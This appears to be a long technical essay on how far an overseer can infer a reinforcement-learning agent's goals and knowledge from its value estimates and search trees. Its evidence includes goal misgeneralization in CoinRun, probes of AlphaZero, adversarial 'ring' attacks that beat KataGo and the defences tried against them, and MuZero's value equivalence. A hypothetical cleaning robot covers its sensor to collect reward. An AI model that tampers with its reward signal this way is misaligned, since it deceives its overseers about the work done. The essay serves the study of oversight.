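The critic forecasts reward, and at a wall with no coin its forecast is false. This could be described as a mistaken prediction that walls give 10 points. Langosco and colleagues instead call what the critic learned a proxy objective, meaning a stand-in for the intended goal, and an actor that followed the critic would seek out walls. A value combines what the agent predicts will happen with how much reward it attaches to that outcome, so a single value cannot show which of the two is wrong.

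### Test situations that separate the candidate goals

Defenders of the argument can reply that an overseer can use more than one value estimate and choose the situations in which to test the agent. If two candidate goals imply different values in some situation, a test there can rule one of them out, as the CoinRun experiments did.

| What the critic might rate highly | Effect of a coin in view | Value at the end of a level, without a coin | Value after passing through the wall |
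|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Raises the value | Low | Low |
| The end wall | None | High | Falls |
| Moving right | None | High | Keeps rising |
| What the researchers found | No discernible effect | High | Fell |

The coin, the wall and the right-hand end always appeared together in the training levels, so it was impossible to tell these candidates apart from those levels. Three well-chosen comparisons ruled out all but the wall.

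The reply has a formal version. Langosco and colleagues treat the agent's goal as an unknown reward function R and update the probability of each candidate after watching the agent follow a path τ:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability of the candidate before the observation, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. Langosco and colleagues use the same approach to judge whether the agent has a goal at all, by comparing how probable the path is under goal-seeking agents and under policies with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked reliably to the wrong square was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when the start moved. The method uses behaviour as evidence, but an overseer could update on predicted values in the same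 way, given a model of the values each candidate goal would produce. Langosco and colleagues note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

Tests can only distinguish between candidate goals that somebody has thought of. One way to find candidates is to look for features that always appeared together in training. In another of the group's experiments, the target in training was always a yellow line, so "seek yellow things" and "seek lines" both fitted everything the agent had done. In test levels with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

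The same reasoning suggests how to train an agent with the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the training levels were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent recorded images from the first 50 time steps of 50 test levels and kept learning from them without reward information. An overseer who knows how varied the training was therefore has some idea, before reading any predicted values, of which wrong goals are still possible.

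### What AlphaZero's chess evaluation responds to

A value of 0.7 carries no reasons with it. In chess, the position might be good because of an extra rook, an exposed enemy king or something no human has a name for. McGrath and colleagues looked for the reasons by predicting AlphaZero's network value from concepts that chess players use. Their model was

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the position's score on one concept, each w is a fitted weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's values. A large weight means the value tends to rise with that concept when the other scores stay the same. McGrath and colleagues fitted the model to 100,000 positions from human games and repeated the fit for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

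In one version of the analysis, the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 of the million training steps, their weights had settled close to the piece values in chess textbooks, which AlphaZero had not been given.

The other version used six broader scores from the chess program Stockfish 8. Material, the balance of pieces adjusted for their positions, began to predict AlphaZero's value at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to predict it at about 32,000 steps. Space became predictive late and had a small weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

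Games between the saved versions support this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, looked at random samples of 100 games before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps assessed material crudely and that the one from 32,000 assessed it well. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

This is useful evidence about what the value responds to, but a poor guide to AlphaZero's goal. AlphaZero assigns high values to positions with an extra queen, but it gets no reward for queens and will give one up if that wins the game. Material matters to it as a means to reward, as keys did in the training mazes. We know this because we know the reward and have seen AlphaZero's sacrifices, but the weights alone would also fit an agent that liked collecting pieces.

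McGrath and colleagues also warn that their method finds correlations and not causes. A concept may predict the value because the network computes something else that usually occurs with it. The weights also describe an average over many positions, so they don't explain the value of any particular position.

McGrath and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that reads a finished network's internal states, to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. From 64,000 training steps on, the probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in that score. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe was too favourable to White in 12, and in all of these White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation leaves such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network takes some account of the next move. Two programs can therefore assign different values to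 a position even if they would predict the same winner, because they divide the work between evaluation and search differently.

### Near certainty in a lost position

A node can also have a high value because the forecast is wrong. MuZero's learned model adds errors, but errors occur even when a program has the exact rules. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. Every node in its tree is a real Go position.

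In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could not see the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, an early version of the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule against early passes, the same adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

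They trained again and got a different attack. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save these stones and doesn't take them. Giving KataGo more search reduced the adversary's win rate, but not by enough to protect it. (A visit in KataGo is a simulation.)

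| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits and loses to human amateurs.

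KataGo's win estimate gave almost no warning that it would lose. For most of a typical game the estimate stayed above 99 per cent, then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, adds that the estimate remained high many moves after KataGo's position was beyond saving. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss.

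Wang and colleagues measured the error as cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. A 50 per cent forecast has a loss of 0.69, and a 99 per cent forecast of a win has a loss of 4.6 if the game is lost. In the games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits per move, its average cross-entropy loss was well above the level for ordinary self-play during most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

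Search did not correct the error because it averages network values, and the network misjudged the whole family of positions. In a discussion of the later research, *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, one commenter suggested that search may also have failed because the network rates the moves that lead to the disaster so low that search hardly ever tries them. An overseer could check this conjecture in the visit counts.

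Self-play probably contributes to this too. KataGo's value predicts the result against an opponent like KataGo, which would not normally build such a ring or handle one correctly. But once the capture is unavoidable, the position is lost against any competent player, so the difference in opponents no longer explains the wrong prediction.

KataGo's search steers towards positions in which the adversary is about to capture a large group, and it gives them values near the maximum. This is better explained by KataGo misjudging the position while still playing to win than by KataGo wanting to lose its stones, which is what an overseer would conclude from the fourth step of the argument. We can tell because we know the rules of Go and can see how the game ends. For an agent in a less familiar environment, a strange preference and a factual mistake could produce the same tree.

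One possible check is to compare the forecasts of two differently trained networks. The adversary's own network evaluated the same positions, and its forecasts were less confident and changed much more slowly. That disagreement would have been a reason to distrust KataGo's 99 per cent. A second network trained in the same way as KataGo would help less, because the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack by Timbers and colleagues, which won 65 per cent of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

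### How the defences have fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

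Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make large rings hard to recognize. New adversaries beat all three defences.

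| Defence | Attack | Visits per move of the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, network of December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
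| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the table almost always lost once the defended program searched more. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, but protection against one version of the ring did not work against the next, even though the versions look much alike to a human and are equally easy to counter.

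The transformer result suggests that the weakness lies in self-play training, or in deep learning more generally, and not in one type of network. This matters for KataGo because its latest major release added support for transformers. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from May 2024 or earlier, so their win rates don't apply directly to current networks.

The most recent evidence is anecdotal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (August 2026) reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles, had said in a livestream that humans can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb". He said the player makes messy, seemingly foolish moves, which the program follows until it is worn down, and that this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, one of the team, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's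 games and also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

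## What MuZero's hidden states can leave out

People could see KataGo's mistakes because every node in its tree is a Go position. A MuZero node is a hidden state with no fixed meaning, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. Some facts about the world can therefore be missing from every node even when the agent performs well. The theory of value equivalence describes which facts can be missing.

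### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when two models are interchangeable for planning. A model here consists of a function r, which gives the expected reward for an action in a state, and a function p, which gives the probability of each next state. Together with a policy π, a model defines a Bellman operator T. This operator takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and updates it by looking one step ahead:

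T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

The policy supplies the action A, and p supplies the next state S′. Write T̃ for the operator of a learned model. The learned model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Many models can pass this test because it compares only expected values. Suppose an action always leads to state M in the real environment, and v is 0 at state L, 5 at M and 10 at H. A model in which the action leads to L or H with equal probability also gives an expected value of 5, although it never reaches M. A second function that is 1 at M and 0 elsewhere would reveal the error, since its expected value is 1 in the environment and 0 in the model.

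Each additional policy or function can rule out more models, and Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast the set of remaining models shrinks. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for 4 independent policies and 10 independent functions still leaves a family of models with up to 36,000 dimensions. With 100 independent functions, as many as there are states, only the true model remains.

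Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a network of limited size can use its capacity for what matters for planning. They tested this on small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state, especially when both were very small.

### The proper class and MuZero's loss

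In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) extend the definition to k updates in a row:

Mᵏ(Π, V) = all models with T̃_πᵏ v = T_πᵏ v for every π in Π and every v in V.

As k grows, the function v matters less, because discounting shrinks its weight to γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.5 per cent. In the limit only the rewards along the way count, and the condition becomes

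M^∞(Π) = all models in which every policy π in Π has the same value function as in the environment.

Grimm and colleagues call this property proper value equivalence. A model in the proper class can get individual steps wrong as long as the errors cancel out over the whole future. Even if Π contains every possible policy, the class usually contains many models. All of them are good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in any one of them is also optimal in the real environment.

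In one of their experiments, the researchers trained such a model to give every policy its correct value in a grid of four rooms where the agent cannot move diagonally. They then ran the same optimal policy in the environment and in the model, and the model's paths contained many diagonal moves. Anyone who used such a path to predict where the agent would walk would be wrong, even though the predicted values were right.

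To connect this theory to MuZero, Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of its loss, with squared errors for value and reward and no policy term. They proved that

C · E[loss] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π‖²,

where π is the behaviour policy, K is the number of unrolled steps, and both sides average over the states that the agent visits. If the loss were zero, the model would belong to the proper class for π. The proof assumes that the error in the value function is nowhere much larger than its average.

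This guarantee is limited because it covers only one policy, whereas the result about optimal planning needs all deterministic policies. The constant C is also large. With MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, ten-step value targets and K = 5), the formula in the proof makes it more than 4,700, so a small nonzero loss guarantees little. The proof also needs a discount below 1, so it doesn't cover MuZero's board games. Grimm and colleagues found that also training MuZero on the values of its past policies slightly improved its performance in Atari. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) report that the model's errors grow as a policy departs from the behaviour policy.

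MuZero's actual loss is stricter than the simplified one in that the network must also predict the policy. In their earlier paper, Grimm and colleagues treat the policy outputs as additional functions in V and suggest that this variety may explain why MuZero outperforms similar methods.

### How two situations can produce the same tree

MuZero's loss measures how well the network predicts reward, value and policy. If two situations have the same reward, value and policy, both now and after every possible sequence of actions, the representation function can give them the same hidden state without making any of the network's predictions worse, so the loss doesn't rise.

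If MuZero encodes two situations as the same hidden state, the search derives every number in both trees from that state. The trees are therefore identical, apart from the random noise added in training and the list of legal actions at the root, even if the difference between the situations matters to a person.

The search also helps keep the two situations merged. Two roots with the same hidden state get the same visit counts, so later training on the resulting policy targets doesn't teach the network to separate them.

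The condition is strict because it requires agreement after every possible sequence of actions. But if two situations differ only slightly in future reward, merging them adds only a little error, and a small network may do better by using its capacity elsewhere.

This is a problem for oversight because overseers often want to check things the designers left out of the reward. If the reward covered every harmful side effect, the predicted rewards would already reflect them.

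### A robot and a vase

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for putting a parcel on a table and no reward for anything else. Two mirror-image corridors lead to the table, one on the left and one on the right. Either way, the robot needs three actions: enter the corridor, go through it and put down the parcel. If the robot goes right, it breaks a vase standing in the corridor, but this doesn't slow it down.

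With γ = 0.9, the return for entering either corridor is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. It divides the state into x, here the positions of the robot and the parcel, and y, here the condition of the vase. If the value of every policy depends only on x, a model in the proper class can give y any behaviour. In the model, the vase might break, stay whole, break when the robot takes the left-hand corridor, or not exist.

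The simplest hidden state for this task is a count of the actions left before the reward. Since the corridors are mirror images, the state doesn't need to record which one the robot entered. With equal priors, a search of 50 simulations gives each corridor 25 visits and a search value of 8.1. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 10 in both branches, and the hidden states can be identical too.

Now suppose that early training happened to favour the right-hand corridor, and the prior for that corridor has grown to 0.9. The search then gives it 45 of the 50 visits. An overseer who knows about the vase might suspect that the robot is trying to break it, but the search tree would be the same if the vase stood on the left.

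Each branch of a MuZero tree is still labeled with a real action, so an overseer with a map of the building or a simulator can replay "enter right, go through, put down the parcel" and find out that the vase breaks. That information comes from the map or the simulator, whereas in an AlphaZero tree the overseer could read it directly from the node.

Suppose the designers add a penalty of 1 for breaking the vase. The return for the right-hand corridor falls to 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2, and a model that merges the two corridors makes worse predictions. A well-trained model therefore predicts a reward of −1 for the second action on the right. But its hidden state only has to encode the −1 reward, not the reason for it. An equal penalty for making noise in the corridor would produce the same predicted rewards and values in the search tree.

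### Tampering with the reward signal

MuZero's hidden state can also leave out whether the agent is doing its task at all. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point at every step when a sensor reports a clean floor. It can clean the floor or put a cloth over the sensor, which also makes the sensor report a clean floor. If each plan takes two actions and then earns 1 point at every step, both plans have a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 with γ = 0.9.

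MuZero is trained to predict the reward that the agent observed, so data collected with a covered sensor is correct under the loss. A clean floor and a covered sensor can therefore share a hidden state that essentially represents only that the agent is receiving reward.

In the vase example, the overseer could at least be sure that the predicted reward meant a delivered parcel. Here the agent predicts the same reward whether its plan leaves the floor clean or dirty. Comparing the agent's forecasts with later events doesn't reveal the difference either, because the agent receives the predicted points on time under both plans.

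Cleaning the floor and covering the sensor earn exactly the same reward only in special cases. If the floor keeps getting dirty, honest cleaning might earn a point on only 8 steps out of 10, while the covered sensor still earns one on every step. The model then has to represent the two differently, and the overseer sees that one branch has a higher value and steadier reward. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering, since a better way of cleaning could produce the same numbers.

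The agent's experience also matters. If the robot has never covered the sensor, the network has never been trained on what happens next. Any value in that branch is therefore extrapolated from other situations, and the tree doesn't label it as extrapolated.

### Detail that the task forces a model to keep

These examples show what a hidden state need not contain, but trained hidden states may still contain it. The root's hidden state is computed from an observation that may well show the vase, and no term in the loss rewards discarding this information, so some trace of it can remain. Only tests on trained networks, with decoders or probes, can show whether it does.

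The task can also make detail necessary. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can change who wins and which moves are good, so a strong model can't ignore much of the board. The policy loss requires further detail. Rotating a Go position by 90 degrees doesn't change its value, so a model trained on value alone could represent both boards the same way. MuZero has to distinguish them because the best move is in a different place. It can still leave out some details, even in Go, because moving one stone of a dead group may change neither the result nor the moves worth considering.

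Video games contain more details that a hidden state can leave out. The score displayed on an Atari screen usually has no effect on future points, and neither does a decorative background. A robot in a house is also surrounded by things that don't affect its reward.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that a method resembling MuZero can learn to estimate the true state in a simple class of problems. The true state is a vector x that changes by x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where u is the control and w is random noise. The learner sees only noisy linear measurements of x and incurs a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at every step. It learns its hidden states and their dynamics by predicting costs. With enough data, it recovers the best possible estimate of the true state, up to a rotation or reflection. The gap between its controller's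 cost and the best controller's cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps of data.

This result assumes that every direction in which the state can vary eventually affects the cost, and the vase example violates that assumption. The result also covers only linear systems and linear representation functions, and Tian and colleagues leave open how far it extends to nonlinear ones. Even where the theorem holds, the rotation matters to an overseer because two training runs can learn the same facts and store them in different coordinates. A method for reading one network's hidden states may therefore fail on the other.

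Training an agent on many goals can also force it to keep detail. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs well on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which can be extracted from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the environment or choose their actions at random, though random choice makes the extracted model less accurate.

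*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's dynamics from an agent's action values. In a grid of four rooms with deterministic movement, the values for a single goal were enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. A windy version of the grid required 4 goals, and a version with teleporting required 20. But these values would contain no information about a vase that affected none of the goals. MuZero normally trains on one reward, so it lacks additional goals, such as "reach the table with the vase intact", that would make its values depend on the vase.

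Even an agent with no explicit model may learn a good deal about its environment. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent trained without an explicit model to play the game Crafter. They changed one thing about a game state, kept the rest fixed and recorded how the predicted value changed. They conclude that the value function had formed a world model after many training steps. The method can reveal only facts that affect the predicted value, so it could not show whether the network also kept facts like the condition of the vase.

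### Models that reconstruct observations

Other agents learn their hidden states by reconstructing what they observe. The best-known are the Dreamer agents, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. During training, a decoder reconstructs the observation from each hidden state, and a loss penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the actual observation. If a broken vase is in view, omitting it from the hidden state makes the reconstruction less accurate and raises the loss.

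| Difference between two situations | Training on reward, value and policy | Training to reconstruct the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| A visible vase is whole or broken | May merge them | Has to separate them |
| A vase that never comes into view is whole or broken | May merge them | May merge them |
| The floor is clean or the sensor is covered, with equal rewards | May merge them | Has to separate them if the camera shows the floor or the cloth |
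| A Go position is rotated | Has to separate them, because the best move differs | Has to separate them |
| The displayed score differs, with no effect on later points | May merge them | Has to separate them |

A Dreamer-style model learns to reconstruct its observations, but its hidden state can still leave out small details. If a vase covers 20 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, or about half a per cent, a small network can omit it with little increase in reconstruction error. The hidden state is also still a vector of unlabelled numbers. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a Dreamer-style model can support good behaviour without having semantically transparent hidden states. An overseer of such an agent looks at the decoder's images, which were at least compared with real observations during training.

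MuZero avoids reconstruction because predicting images, as He and colleagues point out, takes large, carefully designed networks and often wastes capacity on details irrelevant to the task. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a visually accurate model can also be poor for control if it misses structure that matters for reward. For example, the model might miss a ball that covers two pixels but decides the game.

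Some successors of MuZero add a different loss, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The loss pulls each predicted hidden state towards the hidden state that the network computes from the real next observation. This makes the model's steps more consistent with real events, but it doesn't force the network to keep information about the vase. If the representation function also leaves out the vase when it encodes real observations, the prediction and its target still match.

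An overseer who knows in advance which facts matter doesn't need the model to reconstruct everything. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes judging a model against a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes. For MuZero, the declared outcomes could include the condition of the vase, and an extra loss could train the model to predict it. The hidden states would then have to record the vase's condition, but they could still leave out any fact that nobody declared.

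### Random environments

The original MuZero predicts a single next hidden state for each action, even if the real environment has several possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The model can still predict the correct expected value by producing a hidden state with a network value of 5, but that hidden state represents neither outcome. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can always predict the expected value one step ahead exactly, though their proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model.

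Longer paths can mislead in another way. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors hides a reward of 10, and the agent sees the coin before it chooses. A well-trained agent always picks the correct door, so in its stored games both "toss, left door" and "toss, right door" always end with 10 points. A model that fits these games exactly predicts 10 for both doors when the search starts before the toss. That prediction is correct for the games in which this agent picks the left door, but too high for an agent that picks the left door regardless of the coin.

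A model that draws its next state at random could represent both outcomes separately, but Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's loss penalizes such a model even when its probabilities are correct. The loss compares the value of a predicted state with the value of a real one, and the two are drawn independently. In the example with values of 0 and 10, a correct random model matches the real value half the time and is off by 10 the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 5 has an average squared error of 25, so minimizing the loss favors it over the correct model.

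Voelcker and colleagues call a loss uncalibrated if its minimum can exclude the correct answer in this way. They find that MuZero's loss is uncalibrated for random models and calibrated for deterministic ones, whether or not the environment is random. To correct the loss, they draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance of the samples' values and subtract it. In the example, this removes 25 from the correct model's error and nothing from the other's, so the two models have equal error.

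The correction reliably gave the most accurate values in tests on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, except in those that were almost deterministic. In simulated control tasks, it clearly improved MuZero-style training for humanoid bodies and made less difference for dog-like ones.

The correction doesn't repair the values of individual states. MuZero's loss trains the value function on the same mismatched pairs, so a state worth 0 and a state worth 10 are both pulled towards 5, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend learning the values with a separate, conventional loss. Without one, a tree with a branch for each chance outcome could give a good future and a bad one nearly the same value. They note that the version of MuZero for games of chance uses a stochastic model without adapting the loss to it, although its different architecture complicates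 the analysis.

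## How accurate the imagined futures are

A model that leaves out the vase can still be useful to an overseer if it predicts rewards and values correctly, which is all that value equivalence requires. Jinke He and colleagues (ECAI 2024) tested whether trained MuZero models have this property. They found that the models are accurate for a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour, but less accurate for longer paths and for actions the agent seldom takes.

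### Three tasks and two measures of error

The experiments used three tasks in which an action in a given state always has the same result. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft. In Breakout, an Atari game, it moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, each with a different random seed, and saved every network at several points in training.

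Throughout training, the agents scored substantially higher with search than when they sampled actions directly from the policy prior. This doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because the search also uses network values, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers therefore measured the model by its predicted rewards alone. For a state and a sequence of h actions, they compared

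v = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ with v̂ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ.

The u terms are the rewards the agent gets by taking those actions in the real task, and the r terms are the rewards the model predicts when it unrolls the same actions. The error for the sequence is |v − v̂|. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after the agent has earned six points but the model predicts eight, the error with γ = 0.997 is 0.997⁶ + 0.997⁷ = 1.96.

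The error for a policy is |E[v − v̂]|, where E averages over the sequences the policy would produce, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a policy follows two sequences equally often, and the model overrates one by 2 and underrates the other by 2, the model's error for the policy is zero. An overseer usually reads one branch at a time, and a small error for the policy does not guarantee a small error for that branch.

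Both measures leave out the network's value estimate at the end of the path, so they don't directly test the prediction that makes up most of the search value in an Atari game with steady rewards. They would provide little information about most board game positions, because no reward comes before the end of the game.

### Errors along the agent's own behaviour

The easiest test for the model is to predict the rewards of the behaviour policy, which produced its training data, from states the agent actually visits. He and colleagues used horizons no longer than the number of steps the model unrolls in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Errors were close to zero over short horizons in all three tasks. They grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state and inherits its errors. Errors were much larger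 in a further experiment with 50-step horizons.

So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy, the one case that the proof by Grimm and colleagues covers. The form of the loss is probably not the cause, since Voelcker and colleagues found it calibrated for deterministic models. More likely causes are limited data, limited network size and imperfect optimization.

### Actions the agent seldom takes

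A search tree also contains paths the agent would rarely follow. To test the model on these, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions and the others have four, so there are 256 sequences for each state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to produce them and computed the model's error for each.

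The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error. He and colleagues found this in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined, and the pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on. They suggest it became clearer because the agent's behaviour becomes more deterministic. MuZero's training unrolls the model only along actions the agent took, so an agent that almost always does the same thing provides few examples of other actions.

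Many of the 256 sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter. The next experiment instead used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model doesn't predict high rewards for a better policy, the search has no basis for choosing it, however many simulations it runs.

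The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies collect similar rewards within five steps. The mismatch between models and policies was larger over a 50-step horizon.

### Search without the prior

He and colleagues then tested how well an agent could plan with the model alone. They replaced the network's value estimate for each new node with a rollout of random actions inside the model, using a planning horizon of 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with MuZero's prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. For comparison, they repeated the searches with the real task in place of the model.

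| Task | Learned model with a uniform prior | Learned model with MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but much worse than with the real task | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but doesn't beat the prior alone |

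Even in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the learned model improved on the prior much less than searching with the real task did. Since the search was otherwise the same, the difference comes from errors in the model.

This test is harsher than MuZero's normal search. Random rollouts mostly follow action sequences the agent would seldom choose, and in Lunar Lander they can run for 128 steps, though training unrolled the model for only 10. The complete failures therefore show that the model can't replace the real task in every situation a search might reach. They don't show that MuZero's normal search fails, and the agents score higher with search, which is evidence that it works.

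The prior helps partly by steering the search away from actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, prediction errors along the searched paths were smaller with MuZero's prior than with a uniform one. Training fits the prior to the agent's past behaviour, so it tends to favour the actions for which the model has the most data. The prior has this effect even though nothing in the program measures how reliable the model is.

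### Larger models and other causes of failure

MuZero's results in Go are the best reason not to extend these findings to every MuZero agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave fully trained agents up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, although it had learned its model by unrolling only five steps at a time. In Atari, the gains from search levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the researchers thought a less accurate model might be the reason.

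The Go result shows that a large, well-trained model can be accurate enough to support strong play, but some numbers in the tree may still be inaccurate. Playing strength depends mostly on the values of moves the agent might plausibly choose. If the model gives a bad move a value of −0.9 when the correct value is −0.3, the search rejects the move either way and the agent plays just as well.

He and colleagues studied small agents, whose hidden states had 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, compared with 9,216 in DeepMind's Atari agents. The small agents also used MuZero's original loss. He and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to successors that use additional losses, because those successors may generalize better when data is scarce.

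All three tasks were also deterministic. *λ-models* (2023) had reported that MuZero learns biased values in stochastic environments. Voelcker and colleagues later concluded that the problem occurs only with stochastic models.

Search can also do badly for reasons other than an inaccurate model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that control simulated bodies and plan three steps ahead without building a tree. One of these agents, MR.Q, normally acts without search. Adding search cut its average score on a standard set of tasks from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the score of an older algorithm. The same search helped TD-MPC2, a similar agent with a comparably accurate model, on most of the simulated bodies in another set.

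The main problem was that MR.Q's value function gave inflated values once search chose the actions. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest of the ten estimates in both training and search. After this and a few smaller changes, the agent scored 1.54 with search. The same bias need not arise in MuZero, because it learns from games it played with search, whereas MR.Q learns the values of a policy that doesn't search. Inflated network values also can't explain the failures He and colleagues found, because their planning experiments didn't use network values.

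### Why rejected branches deserve the least trust

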